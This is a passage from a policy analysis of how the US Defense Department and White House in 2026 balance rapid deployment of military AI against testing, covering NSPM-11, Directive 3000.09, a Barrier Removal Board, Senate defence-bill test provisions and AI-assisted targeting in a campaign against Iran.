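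Two of its measures directly affect decisions about evidence. The first is a target of deploying new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. The department is also to use this target as a primary criterion when it buys models. ChatGPT Mil took more than six months to prepare, but later versions can reuse much of the computing environment. Thirty days could be enough to run a prepared set of questions on a new version and have experts judge the answers. It is probably too short for a red team to find new weaknesses, the vendor to fix them and the team to attack again. It is probably also too short to observe how ordinary users cope with the new model's mistakes.

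The second measure is a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute and refer other obstacles upwards. Most of the test rules described so far are department policy, not statute. The strategy neither mentions Directive 3000.09 nor excludes it from the board's authority, so it is unclear whether the board could waive part of the directive. It is also unclear whether Congress would be told of such a waiver, because the notification law covers waivers "under" the directive, which may not include waivers by the board.

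The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering sets up the board. Under Directive 3000.09, the same official oversees standards for developmental testing and is one of the three who approve autonomous weapons for formal development. A person with both jobs knows which test rules are useful and which merely cause delay. But the official also receives monthly reports on how fast the priority AI projects are moving, while the harm from a skipped test may not appear for years. It would help if the board recorded each waived test, the reason, and the person who accepted the risk. The law requires some of this for weapons waivers.

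The strategy also calls for measuring deployment speed, use and effect on missions, and for basing future funding mainly on use and effect. If officials measure effect carefully, an inaccurate system should lose funding. But use is much easier to measure than effect, so a tank finder with many users and an unknown error rate could look more successful than an accurate one that only two brigades have tried.

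### What NSPM-11 requires

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It tells national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and make advanced models available "without delay". It also requires testing, evaluation, verification and validation, and says that all the AI these agencies adopt must have four qualities:

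| Quality | Definition in NSPM-11, paraphrased | A possible test for the tank finder |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | Measure errors in the approved terrain and weather |
| Robustness | It maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside its intended operating conditions | Repeat the trials in snow, with a dirty lens and against disguised tanks |
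| Steerability | People can shape its internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives | Check whether engineers can make it miss a few more tanks in return for marking fewer buses |
| Controllability | People can monitor its operation and results and correct it when needed | Time how long a crew takes to notice a run of false marks and stop them |

The memorandum sets no thresholds for these qualities. Robustness is the hardest to demonstrate because there is no limit to the conditions a system was not built for. An official could reasonably ask for a list of such conditions, the system's measured performance in each, and a plan for when the crew should turn it off.

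Another clause requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If agencies enforce this, an army should at least know when its test results are out of date.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* contrasts NSPM-11 with the Biden administration's approach, which relied on voluntary tests of advanced models through the civilian National Institute of Standards and Technology. NSPM-11 brings testing inside the national security agencies and makes assurance a condition of the contract. Government testers with clearances can examine classified uses that civilian testers might never see, but they work for the same leaders who want quick results.

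In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) complain that the memorandum neither names an office responsible for assurance nor directs money to it. This is only partly fair, because the memorandum assigns the NSA's director and the Director of National Intelligence to produce standard test methods, and several agencies to write a joint assurance strategy. But it does not name anyone to run the tests on each new system or to stop the deployment of a system that fails them.

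### The revised directive and the other deadlines

NSPM-11 gave the department 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a new version of Directive 3000.09. The department does not appear to have published one by early December. It may have finished a new version without announcing it, but the 2023 directive remains the basis for approving autonomous weapons until the department issues a replacement.

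Other work was due on the same day, including a plan for computing facilities, which should include an AI test range if Congress funds it. The standard test methods and the assurance strategy were due by 3 October. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the agencies met these deadlines. The agencies had to submit the test methods to White House officials before publishing them "where appropriate", so they could have met the deadline without releasing anything.

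The revision matters partly because definitions determine which weapons get a senior review. In Just Security, Tan (2026) argues that people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means but that the Pentagon's definitions need an update, not an overhaul. Even a Pentagon official has described the policy inaccurately, telling NOTUS in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it allows weapons that select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

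Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, worried that 90 days was too short to analyse how changes might endanger American troops. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less concerned, telling NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritise reliable weapons and that the current text was written to cope with new technology. The memorandum requires the directive to be reviewed every year, which partly addresses Republican Senator Mike Rounds's expectation that any AI policy would be outdated within six months. However, annual changes could make it harder for programme staff to know which rules their tests must satisfy.

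### What Congress might put into law

Putting the directive's test rules into law would protect them from hurried revision and from the Barrier Removal Board, because a statute is harder to change than a directive. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed this in June in its draft of the defence act for fiscal year 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the existing senior review into law and add criteria for verification, validation, testing and evaluation.

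The operational test office would have to ensure that the weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against an adapting enemy. Operators would need ways to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The department would also collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one place. An official considering a new version of an armed drone could then find out whether a similar weapon had nearly attacked an ambulance the year before.

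The committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the proposal was not an attempt to slow the military down. The committee's Republican majority accepted text that largely followed a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The text also drew on a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, whose provision O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) describe as a way to keep human authority over lethal force. NOTUS notes that the draft does not specify what human judgment would look like in practice. For example, a weapon might have a supervisor and a stop button but give the supervisor two seconds to use it.

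The operational test office would also need staff to carry out the new duties. It lost staff in 2025, and the Pentagon's budget request would have cut its funding by two-thirds. If Congress expanded the office's legal duties without restoring the money, the office would have to either approve tests it had no time to examine or delay weapons because of its backlog.

On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), based on the committee's June bill and a version that the House passed in July. The text was not yet law, and negotiators can change or drop a committee's proposals. Its test provisions include sections on regional test hubs, a test and evaluation repository, and an alternative test route for certain weapons programmes. Another section covers the operational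 test office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports, both of which have been in dispute since the 2025 cuts.

The fiscal 2026 act already requires the department to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, according to the legal research organisation LawAI. The act also created a committee of senior officials to set policy on evaluating advanced AI and managing its risks. The framework could give approving officials a common starting point, but they would still have to decide how many errors are acceptable for each use.

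### The scale of the Iran campaign

The American campaign against Iran in 2026, Operation Epic Fury, shows how many decisions can depend on one approval. Drawing on press reports, Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude, through the Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign totalled 13,000 strikes in 38 days, according to Pentagon figures. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a book on Project Maven that gives a later rate of 5,000 targets in one day.

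Software that suggests a thousand targets a day produces one every 86 seconds on average. If an analyst needs ten minutes to check each target, checking them all takes about 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts. At 5,000 targets a day, 20 analysts each working one eight-hour shift would have less than two minutes per target. The time available for each check therefore depends on staffing as well as the number of targets. An official who approves the software because people will check its suggestions should also limit how many it may produce.

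Small error rates also matter at this scale. If all 13,000 strikes had relied on the software, and it had caused 1 in 1,000 to hit the wrong target, there would have been 13 such strikes. The public figures cover the number of targets and strikes, but not how many strikes relied on Claude, how many mistakes were made, or how the military tested Claude and Maven together beforehand.

Early in the war, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that they had labelled as a military site, reportedly because of outdated data. NOTUS writes that the strike drew attention to the use of AI in targeting, but it does not report that Claude chose the school. The strike is therefore weak evidence about the model, but it is better evidence that testing a model alone is not enough, because even a perfectly accurate model would recommend a school if its data described it as a barracks. An auditor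 could look for this problem by checking when analysts last confirmed the use of each building in the database.

### The case for speed

The strongest reason for speed is that troops can die while a useful weapon waits for approval. In October Hegseth issued a directive to speed up work on weapons against drones. A spokesperson for the task force in charge said it would "not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat", as Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*. Many of these weapons defend bases under an operator's supervision and are already exempt from senior review, so most of the time saved would have to come from purchasing and other approvals. Delay also harms civilians if the system would make operations more precise and reduce civilian harm, as NSPM-11 states AI can do.

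A second argument, made in the January strategy, is that the United States is in a military AI race in which "speed wins". The same concern led Hegseth to announce a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September. Oliverio (2026) describes the command as a response to an acquisition system that cannot keep pace with technology. By early December, an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for establishing the command, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

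Supporters of speed also argue that the military learns things from fielding a system that it can't learn from tests. The strategy calls for putting AI in operators' hands, collecting their comments within days and updating systems faster than an enemy can adapt. A real enemy will use disguises that no red team thought of, and real crews will find uses that no planner expected. This argument is convincing for mistakes that are frequent and easy to notice and correct. If the tank finder keeps marking haystacks, crews will report it within a day. They are much less likely to report that artillery destroyed a bus if the unit recorded the bus as a tank.

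Even Kane and Chaudhry, who criticize the current policy, write that many of the barriers the Pentagon removed were "long overdue for removal". This concession carries more weight than the department's own description of its rules as obstacles. But they also report that the department missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and made no statement about the projects' status. If they are right, rules were probably not the only cause of delay.

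Neither the strategy nor NSPM-11 estimates the lives or military advantage lost because of slow testing. The department could strengthen its case by listing the delayed systems, how long each delay lasted, whether it was caused by testing or by a lack of money or parts, and what the tests found. If testing delayed a system by six months but found a dangerous fault, that should count in favour of testing.

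### What is known about China

The race argument depends partly on how quickly rivals approve their own systems. NSPM-11 says that America's competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties", but gives no examples. It does not show how long China tests a weapon, who accepts the risk or how often Chinese systems fail.

China is a party to Additional Protocol I, so unlike the United States it has a treaty duty under Article 36 to review new weapons. States usually keep these reviews secret, so American officials have little public evidence for assuming either that China skips them or that it takes them seriously.

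Even if China tests less, the United States would not necessarily gain by doing the same. A rival that fields unreliable weapons may lose some of them to its own mistakes. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the advantage goes to the military that uses a technology most widely, not simply to the one that fields the most advanced system first. Wide use requires trained crews and reliable test results as well as early delivery.

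### The case for testing first

Those who want more testing also argue that it would protect soldiers' lives. In a June letter, Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth to explain by the 26th how the revised directive would prevent autonomous weapons and AI targeting recommendations from causing attacks on American troops. He warned that an accident could lead a host country to restrict American access to its bases or airspace. That would give an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded system into causing an accident. The danger is plausible, but the letter is not evidence that such an attack has happened.

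Failures can also destroy trust in an otherwise useful system. Kane and Chaudhry argue that crews will learn to distrust a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified, and will then work around it. GAO's testers saw a simple case of this when operators ignored a warning light that was always red. Fluent answers with exact coordinates can also make people trust a model too much. Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 test in which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Those figures do not describe the models of late 2026, but the wide range is a good reason to test each model.

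Third, if the army cuts trials of the armed tank finder to meet a deadline, the lawyer who reviews the weapon has to either impose strict limits or approve it without enough evidence that it is lawful. The January strategy also makes the military's own evidence more important because it requires contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use". Where a vendor's restrictions no longer rule out a risky use, the military has to rely on its own tests and legal advice to judge whether that use is acceptable.

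This case also has gaps. It does not show how much testing is enough, and the public record contains few confirmed accidents that more testing of military AI would have prevented. Secrecy could explain the small number, but so could effective safeguards or limited use until recently. A database of failures and near misses like the one the Senate committee proposed would help settle the question if units could report mistakes without punishment.

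### Weighing delay against failure

An official can make the choice clearer by estimating how many lives would be lost by waiting and how many by fielding the system too early. Suppose enemy drones kill two soldiers a month at a base, and a new automatic gun would halve that number. Two more months of testing would then mean about two more deaths. Suppose those tests have a 10 percent chance of finding and fixing a fault that would otherwise make the gun shoot down a friendly helicopter with 12 people on board. Testing would save 1.2 lives on average, so the official should field the gun now. If the chance is 25 percent, the average rises to three lives and the official should wait.

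Nobody would know these numbers exactly, and the calculation leaves out civilian deaths elsewhere, lost trust and what an enemy might do with a known fault. It still shows which facts would change the decision. If the last three guns from the same maker all had serious targeting faults, 10 percent is too low. If an older gun already protects the base, waiting is less dangerous.

The official may be able to approve limited use. The base could use the gun at once but block it from firing whenever friendly aircraft are within range, while testers work on the suspected fault. A few volunteers could use a supply-planning model with every answer checked, because a clerk can correct a wrong total before anyone orders parts. Software that helps choose targets should get more testing before use, because nobody can reverse a strike. The January strategy sets the same 30-day target for new models regardless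 of their use.

Deadlines can also encourage testing. An urgent waiver could expire after 60 days unless testers had finished a named set of trials. The notice to Congress already has to state how long the waiver should last. If the gun failed those trials, or nobody had run them, the base would have to stop using it or ask the deputy secretary to accept the risk again, this time with the results in writing.
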